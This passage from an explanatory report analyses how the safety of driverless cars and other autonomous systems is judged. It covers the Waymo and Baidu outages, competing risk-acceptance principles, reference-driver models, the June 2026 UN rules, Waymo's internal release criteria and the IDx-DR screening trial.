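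In a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, Waymo (2026) said that its cars had no notable trouble during the first hours of the outage. At about 5 p.m. requests rose far above normal, and at about 5:55 p.m. the company suspended its service. Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 of its cars drove in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. In over 96 per cent of these stops, the car then drove on by itself. Some of the stops were due to congestion and other causes rather than dark signals.

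Fortune (2025) reported that some driverless cars stopped in the middle of intersections, where other drivers had to swerve around them. San Francisco's transport agency identified 42 reported incidents involving driverless cars between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday (*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency*, 2026). Some of the stalled cars held up emergency crews. Most of the reports came after Waymo had suspended its service, because suspending it did not immediately clear the cars from the streets.

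Each request may have been sensible by itself, but hundreds of cars had the same reason to send one at the same time. Waymo had 70 remote operators for about 3,000 cars nationwide, according to KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026).

An example with invented figures shows how such a system can clog. Suppose 800 cars share operators who can answer 50 requests a minute. On a normal day, each car sends a request every 30 minutes, so the operators receive about 27 a minute. In a blackout, each car needs an answer after every five minutes of driving. The operators can still release only 50 cars a minute, so each car gets an answer every 16 minutes on average, after driving for five minutes and waiting for 11. At any moment, about 550 of the 800 cars are standing still.

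Waymo says it introduced the confirmation checks "out of an abundance of caution" during its early deployment. The 7,000 crossings suggest that the cars could often have managed without help. But the company's published figures don't include the number of requests or how often an operator's answer changed what a car did, so we can't tell from them how many requests were unnecessary.

Waymo has since added an alert for sudden increases in requests and a way to mark a region as blacked out so that cars there send fewer requests. The cars will make fewer needless fallbacks and wait less, but operators will have fewer chances to catch a mistake at a dark signal, so the new setting needs its own test.

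Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road safety regulator, wants federal rules that require backup remote operations for catastrophic failures, according to Cyprus Mail's *Waymo's San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026). In the same article, Koopman says regulators should demand proof that robotaxis will handle an earthquake properly. More operators would help little if an earthquake also cut the connection to the cars.

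### When stopping is not safe

On the evening of 31 March 2026, more than 100 driverless taxis operated by the Chinese company Baidu stopped in Wuhan. Police blamed a "system malfunction" and reported no injuries. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Passengers stranded in moving traffic after robotaxi outage in China's Wuhan* (2026), some passengers were afraid to get out because their car had stopped in the middle lane of an elevated ring road, with traffic passing on both sides.

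*萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), from the Chinese technology site 凤凰网科技, reports that the cars lost contact with Baidu's cloud computers, which triggered a "minimum risk" rule to stop where they were, and that several rear-end collisions followed. Baidu has not confirmed this account. The service partly resumed in outlying districts in August, but the company had still not published the cause by early September, according to FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026).

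Stopping removes the danger of hitting something ahead, but it creates an obstacle for traffic behind. At 80 km/h, a driver who reacts in 1.5 seconds and brakes at 6 metres per second squared needs about 75 metres to stop. If a lorry hides the stationary taxi and changes lane 40 metres before it, the driver behind the lorry cannot stop in time. The monitor's threshold should therefore depend on the road, since a needless stop does more harm on a ring road than in a side street.

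Developers can choose a gentler fallback, but gentler fallbacks usually need more of the system to keep working:

| Fallback | What must still work | When it is unsuitable |
|---|---|---|
| Slow down and continue | Perception at short range, steering and brakes | Much faster traffic close behind |
| Pull over | Perception to the side and rear, steering and brakes | No free space beside the road |
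| Stop in the lane | Brakes | Fast roads, tunnels and railway crossings |
| Ask a remote worker | A connection and a free worker | Network failures, or many requests at once |

A draft of a mandatory Chinese standard, completed in June 2026, requires an automated car to use its own systems to handle a failed connection rather than rely on remote assistance, according to 凤凰网科技. Power can also be a limit. On 4 July 2026, some of Waymo's cars ran out of charge and blocked traffic in San Francisco (Popa, 2026, *Waymo robotaxis stalled and caught fire on July 4*).

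Some systems have no safe way to stop. Han and colleagues cite the Japanese lunar lander Resilience, which made a hard landing in June 2025 after its laser range finder gave wrong altitudes during the last few kilometres of the descent. A lander that close to the surface can't wait for advice from Earth, so it needs another way to estimate its altitude.

A company can also act before its cars need a fallback. As heavy rain approached the Bay Area in November 2026, Waymo reduced its fleet and then paused the service at around 11 a.m., according to The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026* (2026). Two cars still stalled, one of them at a flooded intersection. An earlier pause might have prevented this, but routinely pausing earlier would also mean cancelling trips before storms that turn out to be mild.

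## How much remaining risk is acceptable?

A car that detects when it is uncertain and stops in a sensible place will still injure someone eventually. The developer has to decide how much of that harm is tolerable, and engineers have several principles for making that decision. To show how much their results differ, this section applies them to an imaginary fleet of 10,000 automated cars that together drive 600 million miles a year on American roads.

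For comparison, *US Road Deaths Drop To One Of Their Lowest Levels In History* (Potter) reports 1.02 traffic deaths per 100 million miles in the first half of 2026. The first-half rate can be lower than the full-year rate. In 2025, the latest full year in NHTSA's *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic* (2026), the rate was 1.05 for the first half and 1.10 for the whole year. At the 2025 full-year rate, 600 million miles of ordinary driving would kill 6.6 people.

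### Five principles and one fleet

The main principle of British safety regulation is that risks must be as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP). A risk above an upper limit is unacceptable, and one below a lower limit doesn't have to be reduced further. Between the limits, the developer must keep reducing the risk until the next measure would cost far more than its benefit justifies.

The railway standard EN 50126, which engineers began to develop in the 1990s, adopted ALARP (as low as reasonably practicable) but gave no values for the upper and lower limits of risk. *Macroscopic Safety Requirements for Highly Automated Driving* (Junietz, Steininger and Winner, 2019) takes values from a consultancy. The upper limit is about 1 death per 10,000 people a year, close to the risk of dying on the road. The lower limit is about 1 death per 10 million people a year, close to the risk from lightning.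 If a million people share the fleet's risk equally, the limits are 100 deaths and 0.1 deaths a year.

The fleet's 6.6 deaths would lie between the limits, so the answer depends on what the developer could still improve. Suppose a better night camera costs $300 per car a year and prevents one death in the fleet every two years, which works out to $6 million per death prevented. If the regulator values preventing a death at $10 million, the developer has to fit the camera. At $1,200 per car, the figure is $24 million, and the developer and regulator would have to argue about whether the cost is out of proportion to the benefit. ALARP therefore gives no single acceptable level of risk, and it becomes stricter as cameras get cheaper.

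EN 50126 also includes the principle *globalement au moins aussi bon* (GAMAB), French for "generally at least as good", which requires that a new system cause no more risk than the existing system it replaces. The limit therefore depends on which existing system is used for comparison. It is 6.6 deaths per billion kilometres for all American traffic, while the calculations of Junietz and colleagues imply about 1.5 for the German motorway network. Simon Burton of the car supplier Bosch says in the University of York's *How safe is safe enough?* that a developer could also argue that automated driving is a new technology that replaces nothing, which would leave GAMAB without a reference.

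GAMAB also needs a way to compare injuries with deaths. Junietz and colleagues assume that a fatal accident is ten times as bad as one with severe injuries. On that scale, a fleet that prevents one fatal accident but causes 15 more with severe injuries is worse than the traffic it replaces.

Minimum endogenous mortality (MEM) is based on the death rate at the age when people are least likely to die, about ten. Under EN 50126, one technical system may add at most a twentieth of that rate, because people are exposed to several such systems. With recent German mortality rates, the limit is 2.5 deaths per million people a year. If a million people share the risk equally, the fleet may cause up to 2.5 deaths a year. But the limit applies to each individual, and frequent passengers are more exposed. If the whole risk falls on 120,000 passengers who each travel 5,000 miles a year, the fleet may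 cause at most 0.3 deaths a year.

Positive risk balance became influential through a German ethics commission, which concluded in 2017 that automated driving must promise "at least a diminution in harm compared with human driving". Any figure below 6.6 deaths a year would satisfy this, and the commission did not say how far below the figure should be. *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety* (Koopman and Widen, 2024) cites a study by Liu and colleagues suggesting that automated vehicles four to five times as safe as a human driver might be tolerable, but that broad acceptance would take a hundredfold improvement. For the fleet, the tolerable level would be 1.3 to 1.7 deaths a year, and the broadly acceptable level would be one death every 15 years.

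ISO 21448 lists these four principles and permits others. The only other one that Betschinske and colleagues know of is "effectively no fleet incidents", which Stellet and colleagues proposed. Turning it into a number requires choosing which incidents to count and over what period. One possible reading is fewer than one expected death across the whole fleet in ten years, or less than 0.1 a year.

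| Principle | Further assumption | Deaths allowed per year |
|---|---|---|
| ALARP | A million people share the risk equally | Between 0.1 and 100, depending on the cost of improvements |
| GAMAB | All American traffic is the reference | 6.6 |
| GAMAB | German motorways are the reference | 1.5 |
| MEM | A million people share the risk equally | 2.5 |
| MEM | 120,000 passengers bear the whole risk | 0.3 |
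| Positive risk balance | All American traffic is the reference | Fewer than 6.6 |
| Effectively no fleet incidents | Fewer than one expected death in ten years | 0.1 |

The principles diverge further as the fleet grows. With ten times as many cars in the same city, GAMAB would allow 66 deaths a year. MEM would still allow 2.5 among the same million people, so each car would have to be ten times safer than MEM required for the smaller fleet.

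Junietz and colleagues therefore set separate limits for users and passers-by. Users choose the risk and benefit from it, so their limit is higher. Passers-by get no direct benefit, and their limit for new kinds of risk is 0.25 deaths per million people a year. While automated cars are rare, passers-by seldom meet one, so the users' limit is harder to meet. In Germany, the passers-by's limit would become the harder one to meet at about 1.6 million automated cars.

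### Which human is the standard?

The 6.6 deaths include those that drunk drivers cause. Potter reports that 11,904 of the 39,254 road deaths in the United States in 2024 involved an alcohol-impaired driver. Excluding those deaths, 30 per cent of the total, would lower the fleet's benchmark to about 4.6. That is too strict a standard for a sober driver, because drunk drivers also kill sober people in other cars and would kill some passengers of automated ones. If drunk drivers cover only a small share of all miles, the right figure is between 4.6 and 6.6.

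The type of road can affect the risk of death more than who or what is driving. Koopman and Widen report that Pennsylvania's death rate per mile is about five times as high on the most dangerous type of road as on the safest. A self-driving fleet that used only the safest roads could therefore match the state's average and still be much more dangerous than human drivers on the same roads.

Differences in how deaths are counted can also make a company look worse than it is. National statistics count each death once, but a company usually reports every fatal crash involving one of its cars. If two cars collide and one person dies, both cars have been in a fatal crash. Human drivers would have a rate above 1.10 if they were counted this way.

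The comparison with human drivers also depends on which cars the humans drive. Suppose that over some distance average cars have 100 crashes, new cars with automatic emergency braking have 75 when people drive them, and the same new cars have 90 when the computer drives. The computer has 10 per cent fewer crashes than the average car but 20 per cent more than a person driving the same car. Koopman and Widen call this a risk subsidy, because the benefit of emergency braking hides the harm that the automation adds. They cite an analysis by Noah Goodall in which early users of one driver assistance feature had an estimated crash rate 11 per cent higher with the feature on than off.

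If the passengers would otherwise travel in old cars, comparing the self-driving fleet with the average car gives a better estimate of how many people it will save, but comparing it with the same new car driven by a human is a better way to judge the driving software.

### Reference drivers

A reference driver is a model of how a competent person would react in one particular situation. *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk* (2025) finds that both UN Regulation No. 157, on automated lane keeping, and the EU's regulation on fully automated vehicles use human driving as their baseline. The UN regulation includes a reaction model for situations such as another car cutting in:

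- The model driver notices the other car when it has moved 0.375 metres from the centre of its lane.
- Judging the risk takes 0.4 seconds, and another 0.75 seconds pass before braking starts.
- The braking then takes 0.6 seconds to build up to 0.774 g, or about 7.6 metres per second squared.

If the model driver would avoid the collision, the automated system has to avoid it too. Let v be the difference in speed between the cars and a the full braking force. If the other car keeps a constant speed, the gap that the model driver needs is

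d = 1.75v − 0.06a + (v − 0.3a)² / 2a.

If a car cuts in while travelling 10 metres per second more slowly than the system's vehicle, a collision would count against the system only if the gap was at least 21 metres. It would count at a gap of 25 metres, for example, but not at 15.

A computer that started to brake after 0.2 seconds would need only about 11.5 metres. It could prevent some collisions that the model driver could not, and a developer who aimed only to match the model would forgo that benefit. Under ALARP, the developer would have to use the faster response if it were inexpensive and did not cause too much needless braking.

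Waymo's reference driver, NIEON, is a model of an unimpaired driver whose eyes are always on the conflict. Its reaction time depends on how quickly evidence builds up that another road user is doing something unexpected, so it responds sooner to a car that suddenly swerves than to one that slowly drifts. Waymo based the timing on recordings of people in real traffic conflicts.

In 2022 Waymo published simulations of real fatal crashes in and around Chandler, Arizona. It replaced the driver who had to respond to someone else's action, first with the NIEON model and then with its own software.

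| Simulated driver | Collisions avoided | Reduction in serious injury risk |
|---|---|---|
| NIEON | 62.5% | 84% |
| Waymo's software | 75% | 93% |

NIEON is a demanding standard, since no real driver watches the right place all the time. However, Waymo built the model, ran the test and wrote the software that passed it. The test also simulated only crashes that human drivers had failed to avoid, so it can't reveal new kinds of crash that a computer might cause, such as by braking for a shadow. A good result therefore doesn't establish that the total number of crashes will fall.

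### The dispute over averages

*Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems* (2025) estimates a system's risk by multiplying how often each scenario occurs, how likely a crash is in it and how bad the consequences would be, then adding up the results for all scenarios. People disagree about whether a large improvement in one scenario should make up for more deaths in another, as it can in this sum.

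Koopman and the law professor Widen reject the sum as a sufficient test. They want an automated car to meet six conditions at once:

- a positive risk balance against human drivers in comparable conditions and vehicles;
- no net transfer of risk to vulnerable or disadvantaged groups;
- almost no driving that would be negligent in a person, together with skill at avoiding other people's mistakes;
- conformity with the industry's safety standards;
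- no unreasonable risk from any single behaviour;
- attention to ethical questions, such as who is accountable for a crash.

One of their examples is a technology that halves road deaths, but everyone who still dies is a child getting on or off a school bus. They also quote Goodall, who doubts that people would accept a car that kills 1,000 fewer occupants and 100 more pedestrians. Burton gives a less extreme case, a system that is more likely to hit road workers. Its average risk would hardly change, because most kilometres of motorway have no road workers, but he doubts that a court or the public would tolerate it.

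Koopman and Widen want courts to treat a computer driver's negligence as they treat a person's, and to hold the manufacturer responsible. A person who has driven perfectly for 40 years still gets no allowance for running a red light while drunk. They also object to counting only the crashes that a robotaxi was at fault for. If other drivers rear-end robotaxis twice as often as other cars, the robotaxis are probably braking in ways that people don't expect, even if the law blames the driver behind. A company should therefore show that its cars have fewer crashes overall as well as fewer that are their fault.

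Families for Safe Streets, an American organisation that supports crash victims, proposes a simpler rule in Streetsblog USA's *Driverless Cars Could Save Tens of Thousands of Lives*. Automated cars must be at least ten times safer than human drivers on average across their operational design domains (ODDs), and no less safe than human drivers in any one of them. For the imaginary fleet, the average requirement allows 0.66 deaths a year. The table uses invented figures to show how a fleet could meet that requirement but still be less safe than human drivers in one ODD.

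| Conditions | Miles per year | Deaths with human drivers | Deaths with the fleet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day | 400 million | 3.0 | 0.05 |
| Night | 180 million | 3.3 | 0.04 |
| Heavy rain | 20 million | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| All | 600 million | 6.6 | 0.59 |

This fleet is 11 times safer than human drivers overall, but in heavy rain it is more dangerous than they are. Dividing the conditions more finely makes the rule stricter. The fleet would pass if day and heavy rain were a single domain.

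Supporters of a net-benefit bar reply that deaths caused by human drivers matter just as much as those caused by automated vehicles. Kalra and Groves use the same point to argue for early deployment. In Goodall's example, refusing the technology would save 100 pedestrians, but 1,000 occupants would die. The German commission also accepted technically unavoidable risks as long as the overall balance is positive.

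Junietz and colleagues note that each new generation of airliners had a higher fatal accident rate at first than the aircraft already in service, but the lowest rate of all after five to ten years. They argue that nobody could have proved the new aircraft safer in advance, and that a stricter approval process would have prevented this progress. They would therefore accept a small temporary increase in fatal accidents from automated cars, about 23 a year on German motorways, and require a clear improvement later.

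Aviation is an imperfect precedent because passengers on a new airliner benefited from the flight, while a pedestrian put at risk by an automated car may never use one. Koopman and Widen find it ethically controversial to expose people to extra risk now so that others will be safer later. According to a 2020 European Commission report they cite, no category of road user should face more harm, even if total harm falls.

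The two sides should often agree. If the fleet in the table stopped operating in heavy rain and its passengers drove themselves, deaths in the rain would fall from 0.5 to 0.3 a year. A supporter of the net-benefit bar should want that restriction too, if the cars can recognise heavy rain in time. Both sides should also support a modest repair that would protect road workers, since repairing the car saves more lives than leaving it alone.

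A conflict between groups remains when no restriction can keep a system away from the people it endangers. Suppose a car is safer for its occupants but slightly more dangerous for pedestrians everywhere it drives, and nobody knows how to fix the added danger. Someone then has to decide whether the lives saved justify the additional pedestrian deaths, and more test data would not settle the question.

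### What makes a risk unreasonable?

Most rules for automated cars define safety as the absence of unreasonable risk, rather than as positive risk balance. An industry white paper quoted in *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* defines a risk as unreasonable if it is unacceptable in its context according to society's moral concepts. This sets no numerical limit, and *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* criticises the white paper for leaving unclear how positive risk balance relates to the definition.

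In the United States, according to Koopman and Widen, the factors in judging whether a risk is acceptable include how useful the product is, how severe and likely the harm would be, and whether a better design is feasible. NHTSA usually applies them to one feature at a time, after cars are on the road. In 2022, for example, Tesla recalled cars whose software let them roll through stop signs, which a low overall crash rate would not have made acceptable.

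A fleet can therefore have a positive risk balance and still pose an unreasonable risk. Conversely, a developer may reduce every known hazard as far as feasible and still have a car that crashes more often than human drivers do. *On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems* (2023) explains that ISO 21448 covers both cases by requiring that the residual risk be below the acceptance criterion and that no known scenario could lead to an unreasonable risk for specific road users. A positive risk balance can serve as the acceptance criterion, but it can't replace the check on individual scenarios.

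The EU regulation combines the two ideas differently. It requires a vehicle to be free of unreasonable risk "when compared with comparable transport services and situations". A footnote gives one death per 10 million hours of operation as an indicative limit. At an average of 25 miles per hour, the imaginary fleet drives for 24 million hours a year, so the limit would be 2.4 deaths a year. At 50 miles per hour it would be 1.2, because the fleet would cover the same distance in half the time.

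Manufacturers do not have to use that figure. The European Commission's guidance, *Interpretation of EU Regulation 2022/1426* (Ciuffo, Dona and colleagues, 2024), stresses that it is only an example. The manufacturer chooses the comparable service, the measure and the limit, and must justify them to the approval authority. This is sensible for a slow shuttle on a private road, which has little in common with the average bus or lorry, but it also lets a company seeking approval propose how safe its own product must be.

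*State of the Art Study of the Safety Argumentation Frameworks* (2023) says that calling a system "safe enough" requires an argument, not just a number. The EU approach and ALARP both fit that view. The number still matters, because without one a manufacturer could describe almost any remaining risk as reasonable.

### A bar that nobody can check

A strict limit protects people only if someone can tell whether a car meets it. By the rule of three, the fleet has to drive for 3/D years without a death to support the claim that it meets a limit of D deaths a year.

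| Limit | Deaths per year | Driving without a death for 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| As safe as the average human driver | 6.6 | 5 months |
| EU example, at 25 miles per hour | 2.4 | 15 months |
| Ten times as safe | 0.66 | 4.5 years |
| MEM, with 120,000 passengers | 0.3 | 10 years |
| Fewer than one expected death in ten years | 0.1 | 30 years |
| A hundred times as safe | 0.066 | 45 years |

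All these periods assume that 10,000 cars are already on the road and that their software doesn't change. A developer who wants permission for the first hundred cars would have to wait a hundred times as long. Limits for single conditions also take longer to verify. Based on the earlier table, the fleet would have to drive in heavy rain for ten years without a death to show that it is no worse there than human drivers.

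A year without a death would not show whether a car meets the tenfold limit. A fleet exactly ten times as safe as human drivers has a 52 per cent chance of such a year, and one only five times as safe has a 27 per cent chance. A regulator who demanded a tenfold improvement before release would have to accept indirect evidence, such as simulations and rates of minor crashes. The decision would then depend on the assumptions that connect this evidence to deaths. The developer usually chooses these assumptions, and could get almost any car approved by making enough of them favourable.

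A strict limit can still guide a designer, and the authorities can check it later against crash records. Junietz and colleagues conclude that nobody can prove before release that a car meets any of their limits. They recommend selling few cars at first and monitoring them. This helps only if someone has the power to stop sales from expanding when the results are bad.

Limits on behaviour are much easier to check. If each car in the fleet meets one red light per mile, the fleet meets 3 million in about two days. If it runs none, the rule of three supports the claim that it runs fewer than one in a million. A hundred cars could complete the same test in about six months. The test doesn't establish how many people the cars will kill, but it directly tests one of Koopman and Widen's conditions.

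## Who decides that a system is ready, and on what evidence?

Most of what makes a driver safe is harder to measure than stopping at red lights, so someone has to weigh mixed evidence and decide whether to release the system. In Europe, a government authority approves a type of car before the manufacturer may sell it. In the United States, the manufacturer certifies its own cars, and the regulator can act once they are on the road. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether American clinics may use a program that diagnoses eye disease. Companies that develop AI agents, which are programs that carry out computer tasks on their own, largely decide for themselves whether to release them.

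### The UN rules of June 2026

In June 2026 the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, a United Nations body, adopted two sets of rules for automated driving, Global Technical Regulation No. 26 and UN Regulation No. 185. Bennett Jones' *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) calls them the first global framework for automated driving systems of Levels 3 to 5. At Level 3, a person has to be ready to take over.

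There are two texts because there are two treaties. Countries in the 1958 agreement approve types of vehicle and recognise each other's approvals. Countries in the 1998 agreement develop common technical rules that each brings into its own law. This suits countries such as the United States, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles.

GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), from a website that tracks vehicle rules, lists four main duties for manufacturers:

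- run a safety management system, meaning the company's procedures for finding and handling hazards;
- test the ADS in simulation, on a track and on real roads;
- write a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the ADS can drive safely;
- monitor the cars after sale and report what happens.

Auditors check the safety management system, so they look at the company as well as the car. At Uber, for example, an auditor could have asked how operators' experience with jaywalkers reached the people who wrote the prediction software.

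The rules require an automated driving system to perform "at least to the level of a competent and careful human driver", but set no maximum crash rate. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), an American industry group, quotes that wording from the draft, and a guidance proposal written after adoption repeats it as the requirement of Regulation No. 185. Japan's representative, who co-chaired the drafting group, said the rules rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring than on strict pass-or-fail criteria, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026).

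### Who is the competent and careful driver?

The Alliance for Automotive Innovation supported adopting the rules but objected to this clause. It complained that the draft does not define the human baseline or specify how a manufacturer could show that a car matches it. The group would prefer measurable criteria for particular scenarios.

In May 2026 Britain proposed that manufacturers explain how they apply the clause, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* (2026). It named two possible approaches, which were to compare the car with a reference driver or to check whether the car behaves as a careful driver would. Under a July revision, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, manufacturers may combine approaches, and none is presumed to be better. Manufacturers who use data on real drivers must select and interpret it appropriately.

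The choice of approach can change the verdict on the same car. Suppose a car passes a parked bus at 50 km/h and a child steps out 10 metres ahead. Even if the car reacts in 0.2 seconds and brakes at 7 metres per second squared, it needs nearly 17 metres to stop. A reference driver starting at the same speed and distance would also hit the child, so a test based on that driver would excuse the collision. But a careful driver would have slowed down beside the bus. At 30 km/h, the car would stop in less than 7 metres, before reaching the child.

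A manufacturer should therefore have to check how the car behaves before a conflict as well as how it reacts during one. If the manufacturer can choose just one of these approaches, it may choose the one its car passes, and the approval authority has to be able to recognise when this happens.

Other clauses are worded more strictly. The draft stated that "the driving behaviour of the ADS shall not cause collisions". The Alliance for Automotive Innovation called this unachievable, because sensors can be blocked and other road users can be unpredictable, and asked for a standard of unreasonable risk instead. Its objection is reasonable if the clause covers every collision that results from a blocked sensor, but weaker if "cause" means driving in a way that would be negligent in a person. The draft acknowledged that causation is complicated.

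Some requirements also lack a matching check. In September 2026, Britain listed requirements in Regulation No. 185 that have no specific assessment provision, and assessment provisions that match no requirement, according to GlobalAutoRegs. An authority has to devise its own check for a requirement that lacks one, so two countries could reach different verdicts on the same evidence.

### Evidence after the sale

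The rules also require evidence from ordinary use, and the drafters are still working out which measurements are useful. Crashes are rare, so the European Commission tested whether warning signs of danger can help. Its researchers used recordings of human driving with 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the distance to the vehicle ahead separated crashes from normal driving with an "area under the curve" of 0.883, and time to collision scored 0.832. Guessing would score 0.5. A score of 0.883 means that, judged by distance, a randomly chosen crash looks more dangerous than a randomly chosen stretch of normal driving about 88 per cent of the time.

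That result helps engineers find recordings worth examining. It doesn't establish that a fleet with half as many close approaches will have half as many crashes. An automated car may follow other vehicles closely but react faster. Like subset simulation, near misses also don't reveal failures that have no milder versions.

Manufacturers and regulators also disagree about what to report. The draft required an injury to be reported if someone received "medical attention". The Alliance for Automotive Innovation objected that this could include a person who gets a bandage at a pharmacy. A higher threshold would reduce paperwork, but it would also exclude the minor events that occur soonest and most often.

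### From Geneva to national law

UN Regulation No. 185 was still not in force in November 2026. The United Nations (2026) notified governments of the regulation on 30 July and gave them six months to object, although UN News had expected the rules to take effect about a month after their adoption (*New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*). The regulation will count as adopted unless more than a fifth of the countries in the agreement object. The guidance on applying it may be put to a vote later, in March 2027, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026).

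Global Technical Regulation No. 26 does not bind American manufacturers by itself. NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) explains that each country in the 1998 agreement is expected to start its own process for adopting all or part of such a regulation. A country that decides it cannot do so notifies the World Forum of the reason. American law makes adoption difficult because federal vehicle standards have to be objective and measurable enough for a manufacturer to certify compliance. A requirement to write a convincing safety case does not meet that condition, unlike a test for stopping distance.

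NHTSA's current plan for assessing driving competence is voluntary guidance. In July 2026 it asked for comments on a list of possible chapters, including behavioural competencies, safety cases, and verification and validation. A behavioural competency is something a car must be able to do in traffic, such as giving way to a pedestrian or passing roadworks. GlobalAutoRegs reports that comments are open until 31 July 2027 and that NHTSA may extend the period, so the complete guidance is unlikely to appear before the second half of 2027.

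Competence tests would suit the American system better than safety cases, because a tester can define a manoeuvre and repeat it. Choosing the pass mark would be difficult. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation complained that the UN draft doesn't specify how to measure a behavioural competency or what counts as passing, and NHTSA would have to specify both.

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires ministers to write a Statement of Safety Principles with two aims. Authorised vehicles should be at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers", and roads in Great Britain should be safer with these vehicles than without them. The second aim covers effects that a test of a single car cannot reveal, such as the extra traffic that worries Koopman.

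The British standard is not yet detailed enough to apply. The government asked for evidence on the principles in the summer of 2025, and at that time aimed to put the whole act into effect in the second half of 2027.

### Waymo's twelve criteria

Waymo has had to make such decisions for years without a national test. Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues (2025), in *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk*, describe how the company, which employs them, reviews each new version of its driving system. It uses twelve criteria:

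| Criterion | What reviewers examine |
|---|---|
| System safety | Hazard analyses, and whether engineers have carried out the resulting safety requirements |
| Cybersecurity | How easily an attacker could succeed, and with what consequences |
| Verification and validation | Written requirements, and the risk from any without a passed test |
| Collision avoidance testing | Conflicts that other road users start, compared with a reference driver |
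| Predicted collision risk | Expected collisions per million miles, compared with human drivers |
| Impeded progress | Improper stops, slow driving and cars that need recovery |
| Rules of the road | Compliance with traffic law |
| Vulnerable road users | Results for pedestrians, cyclists, scooter riders and motorcyclists |
| High-severity assessment | Scenarios that could badly injure someone |
| Conservative severity estimates | Software bugs, rated by their worst plausible outcome |
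| Risk management | Missing or inadequate requirements, and deadlines for resolving serious ones |
| Field safety | New dangers that appear in daily service |

The company uses twelve criteria because no single method covers every source of harm. Several concern the engineers' work more than the car's driving, such as whether they have completed the hazard analyses. Reviewers judge the twelve results together without adding them into a score, and no criterion formally outranks the others. A single event can still block a release, and Favarò and colleagues say this has happened.

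*Collision avoidance testing* describes how Waymo tests its software in simulated or staged conflicts that someone else causes, such as a car turning across its path. In each scenario, Waymo rates the software as better than, worse than or equal to a reference driver, based on whether a collision occurs and how severe it is. Each group of scenarios has its own minimum score. Suppose the software does better in 20 out of 100 scenarios, worse in 8 and equally well in the rest. The group's overall score is positive, but all eight worse results could involve cyclists at night. Waymo also reviews results for vulnerable road users separately, which gives it another chance to notice such a pattern.

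*Predicted collision risk* covers what the scenarios leave out. Analysts combine real collisions with simulated ones, including simulations of how near misses could have turned out, then compare the collision rate at each level of severity with that of human drivers. They also check whether the new version does worse than earlier ones.

Suppose a self-driving car has 5 real collisions in a 10-million-mile test, and another 20 that occur only in simulation. Its predicted rate is 2.5 collisions per million miles, better than a human rate of 3. But if the simulated drivers avoid collisions better than real ones, and a realistic simulation would have produced 30 collisions rather than 20, the rate rises to 3.5, worse than the human rate. The comparison therefore depends on how accurately the simulation models other road users.

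*The high-severity assessment* deals with scenarios in which someone could be badly hurt, even if the car rarely meets them. Reviewers check how many of the foreseeable scenarios the tests cover, how the car performs in them, and how often engineers still discover new ones. Frequent discoveries are a reason not to trust the list, as in the earlier estimate of unseen failure types. Reviewers give priority to scenarios above a frequency threshold, published as ">X% per grouping".

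### Approval with limits

Three groups of Waymo employees take part in approving a new version. Each evaluation method has an owner, who proposes targets and reports the results. A steering committee of senior technical and managerial staff reviews the reports and drafts a recommendation. A Safety Board then approves or changes the targets and makes the final decision. The company sets or reconfirms the targets before each evaluation, which makes it harder to lower a target just to pass a version that failed it.

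The board also decides how widely to use the software. It can exclude difficult conditions such as dense fog, release the software gradually, cap the fleet's total mileage, and divide the miles among cities. Two cities may both have rain within the permitted range but differ in how heavily it usually falls, so the same software can carry a different risk in each.

A mileage cap, like the staged deployment described earlier, limits the number of injuries if a prediction is wrong, but it does not lower an individual passenger's risk per mile.

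Favarò and colleagues give no numerical targets. They argue that industry and regulators first need to agree on what to measure, and they refer readers to other papers for some of Waymo's targets. They also say that meeting the criteria is not enough without sound engineering processes. An outsider can learn from the paper which criteria Waymo considers before a release, but not what results would stop one.

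The approval they describe is also entirely internal. A separate team writes the safety case, and another reviewer checks it for bias. These are sensible precautions against engineers believing their own predictions, but everyone involved still has an interest in the company's success.

### A bar fixed before the test

The retinal screening program IDx-DR had to meet published numerical targets. It examines photographs of the eyes of people with diabetes and decides, without a doctor, whether to refer them for more than mild diabetic retinopathy, a disease that can cause blindness. In *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system for detection of diabetic retinopathy in primary care offices* (2018), Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues tested it on 900 patients at ten American clinics. Abràmoff had founded the company that makes the program, but specialists at a separate reading centre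 made the diagnoses it was judged against, using wider-angle photographs and scans of the retina.

Before the trial, the researchers set minimum values for sensitivity (the share of diseased patients the program refers) and specificity (the share of healthy patients it clears).

| Measure | Required | Achieved | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | Over 85% | 87.2% | 81.8 to 91.2% |
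| Specificity | Over 82.5% | 90.7% | 88.3 to 92.7% |

The program met the requirements for both sensitivity and specificity, and the FDA authorised it in April 2018. The specificity result is convincing because its whole confidence interval is above the requirement. The interval for sensitivity extends below the required 85 per cent, so the trial doesn't rule out a true value slightly under that.

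The chance of a wrong verdict is easy to calculate. The trial produced full results for 819 patients, of whom 198 had the disease. With that many cases, a program that catches 80 per cent of cases in the long run would score above the 85 per cent pass mark only about 3 per cent of the time, while one that catches 90 per cent would pass more than 98 per cent of the time. A program that catches exactly 85 per cent would have a roughly even chance of passing.

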